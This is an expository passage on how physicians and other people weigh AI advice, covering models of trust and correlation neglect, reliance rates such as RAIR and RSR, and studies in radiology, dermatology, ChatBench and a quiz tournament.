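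Agarwal and colleagues tested whether radiologists only ever revise upwards because they fear being sued over a missed finding, but found that participants revised downwards when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. The researchers leave open whether participants reasoned badly or misunderstood what the AI's number meant.

The evidence that radiologists neglect correlation is stronger than the evidence that they give the AI too little weight. People's stated probabilities are often too extreme or too cautious, so the researchers repeated the analysis after replacing each one with how often such statements turned out to be right. The weights became nearly equal, at 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading and 0.60 for the AI. The version with correlation neglect still fitted best. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it deserves more caution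 than the comparison of the four conditions.

If radiologists combine the evidence this badly, showing them the AI's prediction on every case may be a mistake. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide up the cases of cloudy lungs. The AI would decide many alone, radiologists would decide most of the others without seeing its prediction, and radiologists would see the prediction in only a few. Even if a missed finding were extremely harmful, radiologists would be involved in only 51% of cases. The calculation assumes that radiologists would read cases the same way even if they knew the AI had already taken the easy ones.

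CheXpert produces only a number, while an LLM also explains its answer, and the explanation may show that the LLM relied on the same cloudy patch. Agarwal and colleagues therefore don't claim that their results carry over to generative AI.

### A model of two opinions

Radiology offers one combination of human skill, AI skill and shared evidence. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models others mathematically. In the model, a person answers a yes-or-no question, with both answers equally likely at the start. The person and the AI each have some clues, which add up to a log-likelihood ratio.

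Each side's capability, τ, is the average amount by which its evidence favours the truth. Individual cases scatter around that average in a bell curve with variance 2τ, so the evidence sometimes points the wrong way. The chance that it points the right way is

accuracy = Φ(τ ÷ √(2τ)) = Φ(√(τ/2))

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A capability of zero gives 50%, the same as tossing a coin. Someone who is right 70% of the time has a τ of about 0.55, and an AI that is right 90% of the time has a τ of about 3.28. By this measure the AI has six times as much evidence as the person, which the two percentages don't suggest.

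Overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. Trust, β, is the factor by which the person scales the AI's evidence. A value of 1 means taking the evidence at face value, and 0.25 means counting it at a quarter of its strength. Trust differs from the weight of advice, which measures how far a numerical estimate moves.

Someone who ignores the overlap completely adds up

own evidence + β × AI's evidence

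and answers "yes" if the total is positive. Kong and colleagues show that this person's accuracy is

Φ( (τ_H + βτ_A) ÷ √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A + 2βλτ_A)) )

where H stands for the human and A for the AI. The top of the fraction is how strongly the total favours the truth on average, and the bottom is how much it varies from case to case. The last term under the root comes from clues that count twice.

Depending on these quantities, the most accurate option may be the person with the AI (which Kong and colleagues call complementarity), the person alone (impairment) or the AI alone (automation). In the model, someone who weighed all the evidence perfectly would always do at least as well with the AI as either would alone, so assisted people can fall behind the AI only by combining the evidence badly.

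### An example with no shared evidence

The figures in this example come from putting illustrative values into the formula, and Kong and colleagues do not report them. Suppose the person who is right 70% of the time and the AI that is right 90% of the time have no clues in common (λ = 0). With ideal weighting (β = 1), the assisted person is right 91.7% of the time. With a quarter of that weight, the assisted person is right 86.8% of the time, which is much better than 70% but worse than the AI alone.

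Suppose the man with leg pain and failing kidneys has either internal bleeding or cholesterol embolism. The doctor is 70% sure it is bleeding, and the AI gives embolism a 90% chance. The doctor's evidence for bleeding is log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85, and the AI's is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. These add up to −1.35, which puts the chance of bleeding at about 21%, so the doctor should switch to embolism. But if the doctor gives the AI's evidence only a quarter of its weight, it counts for −0.55. The sum is then +0.30, and the doctor stays with bleeding, at about 57%.

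How much trust does the person need just to match the AI? Without overlap, the assisted person and the AI are equally accurate when

(τ_H + βτ_A)² ÷ (τ_H + β²τ_A) = τ_A

Multiplying out gives

τ_H² + 2βτ_Hτ_A + β²τ_A² = τ_Hτ_A + β²τ_A²

The β² terms cancel, and dividing the rest by τ_H leaves τ_H + 2βτ_A = τ_A, so

β = ½ × (1 − τ_H/τ_A)

For this pair, anyone who gives the AI's answers a weight below about 0.42 would do better to copy them.

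The break-even point rises as the AI improves. In each row of the table, the person is right 70% of the time without help.

| AI alone | Assisted, ideal weight | Assisted, a quarter of the ideal weight | Trust needed to match the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 80.4% | 76.0% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 86.8% | 0.42 |
| 99% | 99.1% | 98.1% | 0.47 |

Professionals who count the AI's evidence at a quarter of its strength can still outperform a mediocre AI, but not a good one. This may partly explain why assisted professionals fall behind better models, as the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues found. It can happen even if they discount a good AI's evidence no more heavily than a mediocre one's.

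The table also shows that a person much less accurate than the AI can add little to it. Even perfect weighting improves on the AI's 90% accuracy by only 1.7 points. A person who is right 80% of the time could raise the combined accuracy to 93.7%, and would need a trust of only 0.28 to match the AI. Experts should therefore find it easier than novices to match a good AI, provided their expertise doesn't lead them to trust it less.

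In this example, trusting the AI too much lowers the score far less than trusting it too little. Someone who counts the AI's evidence at twice its real strength still scores 91.3%, and someone who copies the AI's answer scores 90%. This depends on the AI being much better than the person and accurately reporting how strong its evidence is.

### When both have seen the same evidence

The assumption of no overlap overstates how much the human's opinion adds. A doctor and a chatbot that read the same vignette share most of the facts, and content steering increases the overlap by putting the doctor's opinion into the chatbot's reply. If the AI in the example had all of the person's clues as well as its own, the person could do no better than adopt its answer every time, which would score 90%. Giving both opinions full weight would score 88.9%, because the shared clues would count twice.

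Double counting a weak AI's evidence can make people less accurate than they would be without help. Suppose a doctor has ten equally informative clues and is right 70% of the time. An AI that has only three of those clues is right about 61% of the time and adds no new information. But a doctor who treats its opinion as independent counts those three clues twice. If they point the wrong way, they can now outweigh the other seven, and the doctor's accuracy falls to 69.0%.

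A stronger AI can therefore do more harm than a weaker one. An AI with only one of the doctor's ten clues would reduce the doctor's accuracy to 69.4%, so giving it three clues instead of one makes the AI more accurate but the doctor less accurate. The harm shrinks as the AI gets more of the doctor's clues, and disappears when it has all ten. Every clue then counts twice, which makes the doctor overconfident but doesn't change any answers.

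Low trust protects the doctor here. A doctor who gives the AI with three clues a quarter of the normal weight scores 69.9%, almost as high as without the AI. In general, Kong and colleagues show that the AI can make someone with complete correlation neglect do worse than they would unassisted only if λ, the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, is greater than 1 − β/2, where β is the person's trust in the AI. That share must be more than half with full trust (β = 1), and more than seven eighths with a trust of 0.25.

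So urging people to trust the AI more isn't always wise. If they double count and the AI is weak, their distrust partly offsets the double counting, but it also makes them fall behind the AI sooner when it is strong. For someone who double counts, more trust raises both how capable an AI must be before it helps and how capable it must be before it would do better alone.

The protection matters little in these examples, though. If the doctor who is right 70% of the time fully trusts the AI, double counting leaves the doctor at most about one point less accurate than with no AI, however much evidence the two share. Trusting the 90% AI too little lowered accuracy by almost five points compared with ideal weighting. Distrust is therefore the more harmful mistake unless the AI is weak and repeats what its users already know. Kong and colleagues recommend that developers train AI systems to supply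 what people tend to miss, which can improve the combined result even if the AI gets no more accurate.

### How much people trusted a chatbot in ChatBench

Kong and colleagues estimated how much people trusted the chatbot in ChatBench, the data set of online workers who answered multiple-choice questions with a chatbot's help. The public data cover 643 workers, about half of whom used GPT-4o and half the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The estimates use only the 315 who first answered alone, stated their confidence, and then got a definite answer from the chatbot. ChatBench users often got no clear advice because they worded their questions badly, but these 315 all had some advice to weigh.

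Participants were right 61% of the time alone and 82% with the AI. With GPT-4o they scored 85.1%, significantly below the 88.4% they would have reached by accepting all its answers. With Llama they scored 79.5%, practically the same as the 78.7% for Llama's own answers.

The estimated trust is 0.285 (95% interval 0.246 to 0.322), so workers gave the AI's evidence a little over a quarter of its ideal weight. The similarity to the radiologists' 0.26 may be a coincidence, because both figures depend on the method. The radiologists' figure rose to 0.60 when the researchers corrected the radiologists' stated probabilities, and the workers' figure ranges from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the analysis treats questions that the AI always got right.

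Workers using GPT-4o followed it in about 70% of disagreements, even though a trust of 0.285 means that they heavily discounted its evidence. The discounted evidence was often still stronger than their own. On questions that GPT-4o got right every time, Kong and colleagues set its log-likelihood ratio at about 5.3, which a trust of 0.285 reduces to 1.5. Workers who felt "very confident" were right 79% of the time, so their own evidence was only about 1.3.

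Calling the rest distrust may be unfair to the workers, because some of it may come from a lack of information. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on a question by how often the model got that question right in about 50 separate attempts, but the workers saw only one conversation. A chatbot can sound just as sure about a question it gets right half the time as about one it never misses, so workers had no reliable way of knowing when to give its answer full weight.

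The researchers also simulated a rule that settled disagreements between worker and AI by choosing the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on that question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%, so better-calibrated trust could recover about 2.6 percentage points. Always accepting GPT-4o's answer would have been slightly more accurate than using the rule.

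With Llama, the same rule did 1.4 points worse than the workers. The rule used only how often Llama got a question right, while the workers could read its answer and notice when the reasoning made no sense. Putting the accuracies above into the break-even formula gives a required trust of about 0.44 for Llama and 0.47 for GPT-4o. Workers with a trust of 0.285 should have fallen behind both, but they kept up with Llama. The model may have underestimated them because it leaves out their ability to spot bad reasoning, which is more useful than a fixed level of trust.

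Chang and colleagues found a similar levelling effect in the full ChatBench study. GPT-4o was 25 points more accurate than Llama on its own, but people who used GPT-4o did only 5 to 9 points better than people who used Llama. The gap would narrow if people trusted the AI too little to benefit fully from the better model, or if they caught the weaker model's mistakes. The data suggest that both happened.

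ChatBench provides less evidence about correlation neglect. The more direct of two methods puts the overlap at only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so workers had little evidence to count twice. The overlap was highest in mathematics, at about 20%, and close to zero in moral questions. One method suggests that workers accounted for about a third of the overlap, while the other suggests they accounted for all of it. Both results are inconsistent with workers ignoring it entirely.

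The model covers only yes-or-no questions, whereas ChatBench offers four options and a diagnosis can have dozens. It also assumes that evidence follows a bell curve, that one level of trust applies to every question, and that the AI conveys exactly how strong its evidence is. Kong and colleagues show that the three regions remain when one answer is moderately more likely than the other from the start, but the other assumptions matter more for a doctor using a chatbot.

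The workers were also not professionals. They earned $5 for the session plus 10 cents for each correct answer, and many of them knew little about the subjects. Professionals have more evidence of their own, so they can match a good AI while trusting it less, but they may also discount it more because they have more reasons for their own view. Kong and colleagues note that their method would work on data like those from the radiology experiment, where the same people judged cases with and without the AI. A similar trial with doctors and a current LLM would show whether the doctors' trust in the LLM is above or below the break-even point.

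## Counting missed corrections and justified refusals

Estimating trust requires a model of how people combine evidence. A more direct approach is to take the cases where a person and an AI disagreed, check which was right, and count how often the person ended up with the right answer.

Average scores can't replace that count. Suppose people get 70 of 100 cases right alone, the AI gets 90, and people with the AI get 80. Suppose also that on 65 cases both are right, on 25 only the AI is, on 5 only the person is, and on 5 neither is. Two very different groups would score 80:

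| Group | Both right (65 cases) | Only the AI right (25 cases) | Only the person right (5 cases) | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stubborn | Keeps 65 | Accepts the AI's answer in 10 | Keeps 5 | 80 |
| Trusting | Keeps 65 | Accepts the AI's answer in 15 | Keeps 0 | 80 |

The stubborn group rejects all the bad advice but also turns down 15 good answers. The trusting group accepts all the bad advice and still turns down 10 good answers, so the same training probably wouldn't suit both groups.

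The gap does tell us one thing. People who follow bad advice are wrong together with the AI, so this can't put them below it. They fall below it only by ending up wrong where it was right, and they make up ground by ending up right where it was wrong:

AI's score − assisted score = cases only the AI got right − cases only the assisted person got right

The gap is 15 − 5 for the stubborn group and 10 − 0 for the trusting group. A gap of 10 therefore means that people rejected at least 10 good answers. This minimum holds only if they saw the same answers that produced the AI's score, and the physicians in the 2023 diagnostic trial did not.

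### A separate rate for each kind of disagreement

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction they need:

RAIR = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they hold on to a right answer against bad advice:

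RSR = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

In the example, the stubborn group has a RAIR of 40% and an RSR of 100%, and the trusting group has 60% and 0%.

Both rates leave out cases where the AI confirms the person's first answer. If a doctor diagnoses an embolism, the AI agrees and the doctor keeps the diagnosis, nobody can tell whose judgement the doctor relied on.

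Neither rate means much without the other. Someone who always copies the AI has a RAIR of 100% and an RSR of 0%, and someone who never changes an answer has the reverse. Someone who tosses a coin at every disagreement has about 50% for both. The rates add up to 100% in all three cases, and none of these people has judged the advice. Only people who can tell good advice from bad will have a total clearly above 100%.

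Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment shows how easily one rate can be misread. They asked 200 members of the public whether hotel reviews were real or fake, and chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict had an RSR of 71.9% and a RAIR of 29.6%. When they disagreed with the AI, they gave up their own answer about 30% of the time if the AI was right and 28% if it was wrong. The researchers took the RSR as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, but these participants were simply reluctant to switch.

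Other participants also saw which words had influenced the AI. Their RAIR was 38.9% and their RSR 69.5%, which suggests a slight ability to tell good advice from bad. The rise in RAIR was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

### Why chat logs are not enough

To calculate these rates, researchers need the person's first answer, the AI's answer and the person's final answer for every case, and a standard for what is right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people follow AI advice when they should. In 20 of them, people answered before seeing the advice. But 20 of the 22 tested novices, mostly lay people or online workers, so such data on professionals are rare.

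The two GPT-4 trials by Goh and colleagues can't be used to calculate either rate, because the physicians recorded no diagnosis before consulting GPT-4. Their initial diagnoses can't be recovered from the logs either, since a query like "causes of leg pain on walking" doesn't reveal what the doctor thinks is wrong. If GPT-4 suggests cholesterol embolism and the doctor submits that diagnosis, GPT-4 may have corrected a mistake or confirmed what the doctor already believed. The unassisted group's diagnoses don't help, because they came from different physicians.

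Some trials record first answers but report too little about them to separate missed corrections from justified refusals. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians who consulted the AI after giving a first answer improved their score for the final diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases, lowered it in 12 and left it unchanged in 83. The unchanged cases could include good advice that the doctor ignored, bad advice that the doctor resisted, and cases with nothing to correct.

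In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (2025), Goh, Bunning and colleagues asked 50 physicians four multiple-choice questions about a patient with chest pain, before and after they saw advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among physicians who had watched a white male actor play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who had watched a Black female actor. The researchers concluded that physicians were willing to change their initial decisions. Some evidently were, but the article reports only net gains, which don't show how many others rejected a correct answer.

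### An account of 736 decisions

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) recorded all three answers from professionals and reported enough to reconstruct what happened. In the study, 46 physicians working in dermatology in 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. Twenty of them had at least ten years of experience after their specialist training.

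The AI was CORA, which searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, then has an LLM answer from the passages it finds. The LLM was Llama-4 Scout, a freely downloadable model from 2025. Physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw CORA's answer with the passages it cited, rated whether each passage supported the answer, and kept or changed their own answer, without ever learning which answers were right.

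Accuracy rose from 70.8% without AI to 82.6% with it. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved, 8 stayed the same and 1 got worse. Across 736 decisions, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. Their RAIR was 64.3% (110 of 171) and their RSR was 64.6% (31 of 48).

Chanda and colleagues don't report CORA's own score on these decisions, but their figures are enough to calculate it. Physicians were initially wrong in 215 decisions, and CORA was right in 171 of those. Physicians were initially right in the other 521, and CORA was right in 473 of those and wrong in 48. In total, CORA was right in 644 of 736 decisions, or 87.5%. The accuracy rates in the article for a subset of 192 questions, each answered by three physicians, imply that CORA got 168 right, which is also 87.5%.

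The same arithmetic gives the count for every combination of answers. The counts below are calculated from the published totals and don't appear in the article in this form.

| Physician's first answer | CORA's answer | Final answer | Decisions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 467 | Agreement |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 6 | Right answer abandoned although CORA agreed |
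| Right | Wrong | Right | 31 | Justified refusal |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 17 | Right answer abandoned after bad advice |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 110 | Correction |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 61 | Missed correction |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Right answer found without CORA's help |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 44 | Nothing right to choose |

The rows add up to 736, and the four rows with a right final answer add up to 608, the 82.6% in the article. CORA was right in 644 decisions, so the assisted physicians fell 36 short of it:

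61 missed corrections + 6 abandoned right answers − 31 justified refusals = 36

The gap of about 5 percentage points understates how much good advice the physicians turned down. They missed 61 corrections, but made up for half of them by refusing wrong answers that someone who copied CORA would have accepted.

The six cases in which a physician abandoned a right answer are odd, because CORA had picked the same answer. The physicians may have changed their answers by mistake, or the cited passages may have made them doubt their first choice. RAIR and RSR exclude these cases.

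A physician who always chose correctly between their own first answer and CORA's would have been right in 692 decisions (94.0%), all but the 44 where both answers were wrong. The actual physicians were right in 84 fewer. They missed 61 corrections, gave up 17 right answers after bad advice, and gave up 6 right answers even though CORA agreed with them. Missed corrections account for nearly three quarters of the shortfall.

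The two rates are practically equal, so they don't show that imbalance. RAIR covers 171 decisions and RSR only 48, because CORA was right much more often than the physicians. The physicians ended up with the wrong answer in a little over a third of each group, which was 61 decisions for RAIR and 17 for RSR. Raising RAIR by 10 percentage points would have added about 17 right answers, while the same increase in RSR would have added about 5. When an AI is this much better than its users, persuading them to accept good advice would improve average accuracy more than helping them resist bad advice, although an average treats all mistakes as equally harmful.

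Physicians showed some judgement. They switched to the right answer in 64% of cases where they needed to, and gave up a right answer in 35% of cases where CORA was wrong, a much bigger difference than in the hotel experiment. Chanda and colleagues place them in the "appropriate-reliance quadrant" because they made the right choice more than half the time in both situations. That label is generous, because Schemmer and colleagues, who devised the rates, reserve "appropriate reliance" for people who do better with the AI than either they or the AI would alone, and these physicians did worse than CORA. Counting missed corrections and justified refusals together, they rejected CORA's answer 92 times and were right in only a third of those cases.

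The study had no control group that answered twice without the AI, so some of the 110 corrections could have come from a second look at the question. In the 44 decisions where the physician and CORA were both wrong, physicians also took a second look and none found the right answer, which suggests that this was rare. The comparison isn't perfect, because these questions were probably harder and CORA's wrong answer may have misled physicians who were close to the right one.

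CORA received the full question automatically, so the 5-point gap comes only from how physicians judged the AI's answer and made their choice. The researchers also used only questions for which CORA's search had found information it classified as sufficient, fewer than half of the original collection. Physicians had to read and rate the cited passages before deciding, a step that a busy doctor might well skip. Their ratings made a large difference to both rates.

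### A quiz tournament with far fewer errors

*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, May 2026) reports much smaller losses. In the study, 23 experienced trivia players formed nine teams and played 24 matches alongside 16 AI systems, built on models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one part of each match, the team agreed on an answer, saw answers from two AI teammates with explanations and confidence scores, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

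Teams' initial answers were right 42.8% of the time, and their final answers 81.7%. A randomly chosen AI teammate was right 59.4% of the time, and choosing perfectly between the two AIs would have been right 77.6% of the time. Here, people with AI clearly beat AI alone. Gor and colleagues report that teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a right answer, and that the AI misled them in 1.7% of the cases where they could have gone wrong. The comparable figures for the dermatology study are 35.7% and 35.4%.

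Most of the contrast comes from the denominators. The 3.9% is a share of the 998 decisions in which the team was initially wrong and the right answer appeared somewhere in an AI's output. In 820 of these, the team was unsure of its answer or had none, so it had little to defend, and it missed only 1.1% of the corrections. In the other 178, the team was confident and missed 16.9%.

The 1.7% is a share of the 666 decisions in which the team was initially right. In 604 of them, at least one AI agreed with the team's answer, so the team had little reason to drop it. When neither AI agreed, teams gave up the right answer in 12.9% of cases, but that is only 8 of 62 decisions. If Chanda and colleagues had also divided by all the decisions in which physicians were initially right, the 17 answers lost to bad advice would have been 3.3% instead of 35.4%.

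The quiz figures also contain an unexplained discrepancy. A team's first answer can't be both right and wrong, so the two denominators should add up to no more than the study's 1,440 decisions. They add up to 1,664. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but there were probably few errors, given the high final scores.

Even on the fairer comparison, quiz teams did better than the dermatologists. One likely reason is that trivia answers, like many diagnoses, are easier to recognise than to recall. The dermatologists, however, were answering multiple-choice questions, so they had already seen the correct option and not chosen it before CORA recommended it. Quiz teams could also discuss the AI's answers. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell which of these mattered.

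A second AI sometimes made things worse. In 31 decisions, one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other offered the right one. Teams missed the correction in 64.5% of these decisions (about 20), which accounted for half of all the corrections they missed in the tournament.

### Small numbers and hindsight

A more accurate AI makes fewer mistakes, so there is less evidence about how people handle them. CORA's answer was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions, and the physician had been right in only 48 of those. Each of these 48 decisions moves the RSR by 2 percentage points. The 95% interval for the RSR runs from 51% to 78%, which is wider than the RAIR's interval of 57% to 71%.

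The real uncertainty is probably greater, because several physicians answered the same questions. Three physicians answered each of 192 questions, and CORA got 24 of these questions wrong. Those 24 account for 72 of the 92 decisions with bad advice, so a few unusually convincing or implausible mistakes could shift the result. Chanda and colleagues' intervals allow for differences between physicians but not between questions.

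A larger study would fix this, but researchers would still classify decisions in hindsight, using an answer key that the physicians didn't have. Schemmer and colleagues call every missed correction under-reliance, but one can result from a sensible decision.

Suppose a doctor has good grounds for being 90% sure of one of two possible diagnoses, and an AI that is right 80% of the time suggests the other. If their mistakes are unrelated, the odds are 9 to 1 for the doctor's diagnosis on the doctor's evidence and 4 to 1 against it on the AI's. Combined, the odds are 9 to 4 in its favour, so the doctor will be right in about 69 of every 100 such disagreements. Refusing the AI's suggestion is therefore the better choice every time. Yet the other 31 refusals would all count as missed corrections, so a doctor who weighed the evidence correctly in every case would have a RAIR of zero in these disagreements.

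Hindsight can also make people look more skilled than they were. Some of the 31 justified refusals in the dermatology study may have been luck, with a physician keeping a guess that happened to be right. If CORA's answers had contained no sign of which ones were wrong, and the physicians had known nothing that CORA didn't, their best policy would have been to accept every answer. That would have produced an RSR of zero and 644 right decisions, 36 more than they made. The 692 right decisions from a perfect choice would also have been out of reach because, as Schemmer and colleagues point out, nobody can detect errors that follow no pattern.

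## When refusing the AI is reasonable

To judge a refusal fairly, one has to set the answer key aside and ask what the person could have known at the time. A refusal is reasonable if, on that information, the person's own answer was likelier to be right than the AI's. It can also be reasonable when the AI was probably right, if wrongly following it would have done much more harm than wrongly refusing it. One rule covers both. Refuse if

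chance that you are right × harm of wrongly following the AI > chance that the AI is right × harm of wrongly refusing it

where both chances already take the AI's opinion into account. If the two mistakes are equally harmful, the rule is simply to choose the likelier answer.

Suppose a patient has sudden chest pain, and the AI diagnoses a heart attack and recommends strong blood thinners at once. The doctor worries that the patient may instead have a tear in the aorta, the body's main artery, in which case blood thinners could be fatal. After reading the AI's answer, the doctor puts a heart attack at 90% and a tear at 10%. Suppose also that giving the drug to someone with a tear does 20 times as much harm as making someone with a heart attack wait for a scan. The expected harm is then 0.1 × 20 = 2 from treating now and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 from waiting, so the doctor should order the scan first.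 In nine out of ten such cases, the patient will have had a heart attack, and the doctor will appear to have rejected correct advice and delayed the right treatment.

The rule depends on what the person *could* have known, not just what they believed. The doctor who rejected cholesterol embolism because of a false belief about its timing could have corrected that belief with a textbook. If such beliefs excused a refusal, almost no refusal would be unreasonable. How much checking one can fairly expect depends on the time available and the stakes.

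### Judging the decision by its outcome

Refusing an AI's suggestion can be reasonable even if the suggestion turns out to be correct. In a hypothetical case, a chatbot that has only the admission notes suggests cholesterol embolism. The doctor has just heard from a radiologist that a new scan shows blood behind the patient's abdomen, so the doctor rejects the suggestion and treats the patient for bleeding. The hospital later discovers that the scan belonged to someone else and that the chatbot was right. The doctor still made the better choice, because a scan showing blood is strong evidence and mix-ups are rare.

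A tired doctor decides that a patient's leg pain comes from a narrowed spinal canal, mainly because the previous patient had one. The chatbot suggests cholesterol embolism. When it disagrees with this doctor on such cases, it is right nine times out of ten, but the doctor rejects its suggestion without reading the reasons. The doctor happens to be right this time, so a researcher would record the refusal as justified, even though the same habit would lead to about nine wrong diagnoses in the next ten disagreements.

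RAIR counts the careful doctor's refusal as a failure, and RSR counts the careless one's as a success. Luck evens out over many cases, so a group's results can still show whether its refusals were a good policy, but not which individual refusals were reasonable.

### Too many refusals, or the wrong ones?

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu et al., 2024) criticizes the usual practice of calling every rejection of a right answer under-reliance and every acceptance of a wrong one over-reliance. This practice treats refusing the AI when the odds were nearly even the same as refusing it when it was almost certainly right. It also confuses following the AI too often or too seldom with following it in the wrong cases.

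Whether refusing the AI is reasonable can be judged by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case and both answers, knows how likely each answer is to be right, and picks the one more likely to be right. In an invented example, a doctor and an AI disagree on 100 cases, and exactly one of them is right each time.

| Kind of case | Disagreements | AI right | Doctor right |
|---|---|---|---|
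| Common disease, full notes | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Diagnosis depends on examining the patient | 40 | 12 | 28 |

The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in the 60 common cases and the doctor in the other 40, and gets 54 + 28 = 82 right. Guo and colleagues call this score the rational benchmark. Always following the AI gets 66 right and always refusing it gets 34. They call the better of these two scores, 66, the rational baseline.

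Suppose the real doctor follows the AI in 50 of the 100 disagreements, with no sense of which ones to choose. On average, 50 of the final answers will be right, which is 32 fewer than the ideal. To see why, imagine an ideal decision-maker who may also follow the AI only 50 times. This person would use all 50 on common cases and get 45 of those right, plus 1 of the other 10 common cases and 28 of the examination cases, or 74 in total. Following the AI too seldom therefore costs 82 − 74 = 8 right answers, which is the reliance loss. Choosing the wrong cases costs 74 − 50 = 24, which is the discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues divide both by the gap between benchmark and baseline, here 16, so that they can compare experiments with different scales.)

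Persuading the doctor to follow the AI in 60 disagreements instead of 50 would raise the score only from 50 to about 53 if the doctor still chose them at random. Learning which cases depend on an examination would help the doctor far more.

Guo and colleagues reanalysed three experiments in this way. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would hardly have improved on always following it. Telling participants how accurate the AI was helped more than highlighting the words behind its verdict. The reliance loss was similar in both groups, but participants who knew the AI's accuracy were better at choosing when to follow it.

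In another study, participants answered questions from a US law school admission test with help from an AI chosen to be about as accurate as people working alone. Participants with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made participants rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues found that participants did follow it somewhat too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

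Part of that loss appears only in hindsight. Each written question has one right answer, so a benchmark built from the recorded results effectively includes the right answers. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this gives an upper limit on what anyone could achieve. They repeated the analysis with a stricter benchmark that groups similar cases together, and report that their conclusions held. But the accuracy of any benchmark depends on its assumptions about what people were able to see.

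### Testing the dermatologists' refusals

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, physicians could base their decision to accept or refuse CORA's answer partly on their own ratings of its citations. We can therefore ask separately whether refusing was a good policy when a citation seemed to support CORA and when none did.

The 219 disputes in which exactly one side was right are the useful ones for judging refusals, because refusing CORA made no difference to accuracy when both were wrong. The comparison in this table comes from adding up counts published by Chanda and colleagues, who don't make the comparison themselves.

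| Did any citation seem to support CORA? | Disputes | CORA right | Physician right in the end | Refusals | Refusals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 144 | 121 (84%) | 101 (70%) | 36 | 8 (22%) |
| No | 75 | 50 (67%) | 40 (53%) | 56 | 23 (41%) |

Always switching to CORA's answer would have produced 20 more right answers in disputes where a citation seemed to support it, and 10 more where none did. CORA was less reliable without that support, but it was still right twice as often as the physicians who disagreed with it. Missing support was therefore a reason for doubt, but not enough by itself to justify refusing CORA's answer.

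The physicians went by more than the citations. They followed CORA in about 127 of the 219 disputes, assuming that those who gave up a right answer adopted CORA's. If they had followed it equally often but gone only by whether a citation seemed supportive, they would have got about 134 right. They got 141 right, so their knowledge of dermatology evidently helped them choose. But they would have got 171 right by following CORA every time, so their knowledge didn't make up for refusing so often.

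Refusals came closest to being reasonable when no citation seemed to support the AI. The physicians were right in 41% of these, and with only 56 refusals the true rate could be around half. Several physicians also answered the same questions, which makes the figures less certain. If wrongly changing a treatment were clearly worse than wrongly keeping it, many of these refusals would be reasonable. The 36 refusals made despite a citation that seemed to support the AI are much harder to defend, since only 8 were right.

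### What the physicians had been told

The physicians didn't know how good CORA was, though the argument so far assumes they did. The invitation described the study as an evaluation of a decision-support tool, without warning that some answers or citations would be wrong. The physicians also got no feedback during the study, so they had no way to find out that CORA was right in 87.5% of decisions while they were right in 70.8% on their own.

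A dermatologist who guessed that both figures were about 80% would have had good reason to refuse whenever they felt surer than usual. The physicians as a group would have given better answers by relying on CORA more, but it would be unfair to call each missed correction bad judgement. The missing information was partly to blame, and it is much easier to fix than a bias. In the radiology experiment, participants at least saw 50 sample cases with the AI's predictions before they started.

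The study also didn't measure how sure physicians were of their first answers. That would have helped distinguish a specialist who knew the right treatment from one who had guessed between two options.

### When the citation misleads

Citations that seemed to support CORA made physicians more willing to follow it, whether it was right or wrong. When physicians were wrong at first and CORA was right, 76.9% switched to its answer if a citation seemed to support it, compared with 34.0% if none did. When physicians were right at first and CORA was wrong, the share who kept their answer (RSR) fell from 92.0% without apparent support to 34.8% (8 of 23 decisions) with it.

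Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a doctor that a man with leg pain and failing kidneys is bleeding internally, and cites a guideline which states that heparin can cause bleeding behind the abdomen. The passage is real, accurate and about the right drug, but it doesn't show that this patient is bleeding. A doctor who checks the source, as doctors are told to do, could become more convinced of the wrong diagnosis.

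Most of the fall in RSR would occur even if physicians used good judgement. On the questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 92.9% of the time when a majority thought at least one citation supported its answer, and 65.8% of the time when they didn't. Someone who accepted every supported answer would be acting reasonably, but would have an RSR of zero in that group. However, the mistakes that get past a check of the citations are the ones that look best supported, and the physician has no further warning. A system that finds a plausible passage for every answer, right or wrong, would make this check worthless without reducing doctors' trust in it. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which adding citations raised stated trust even when the citations were random.

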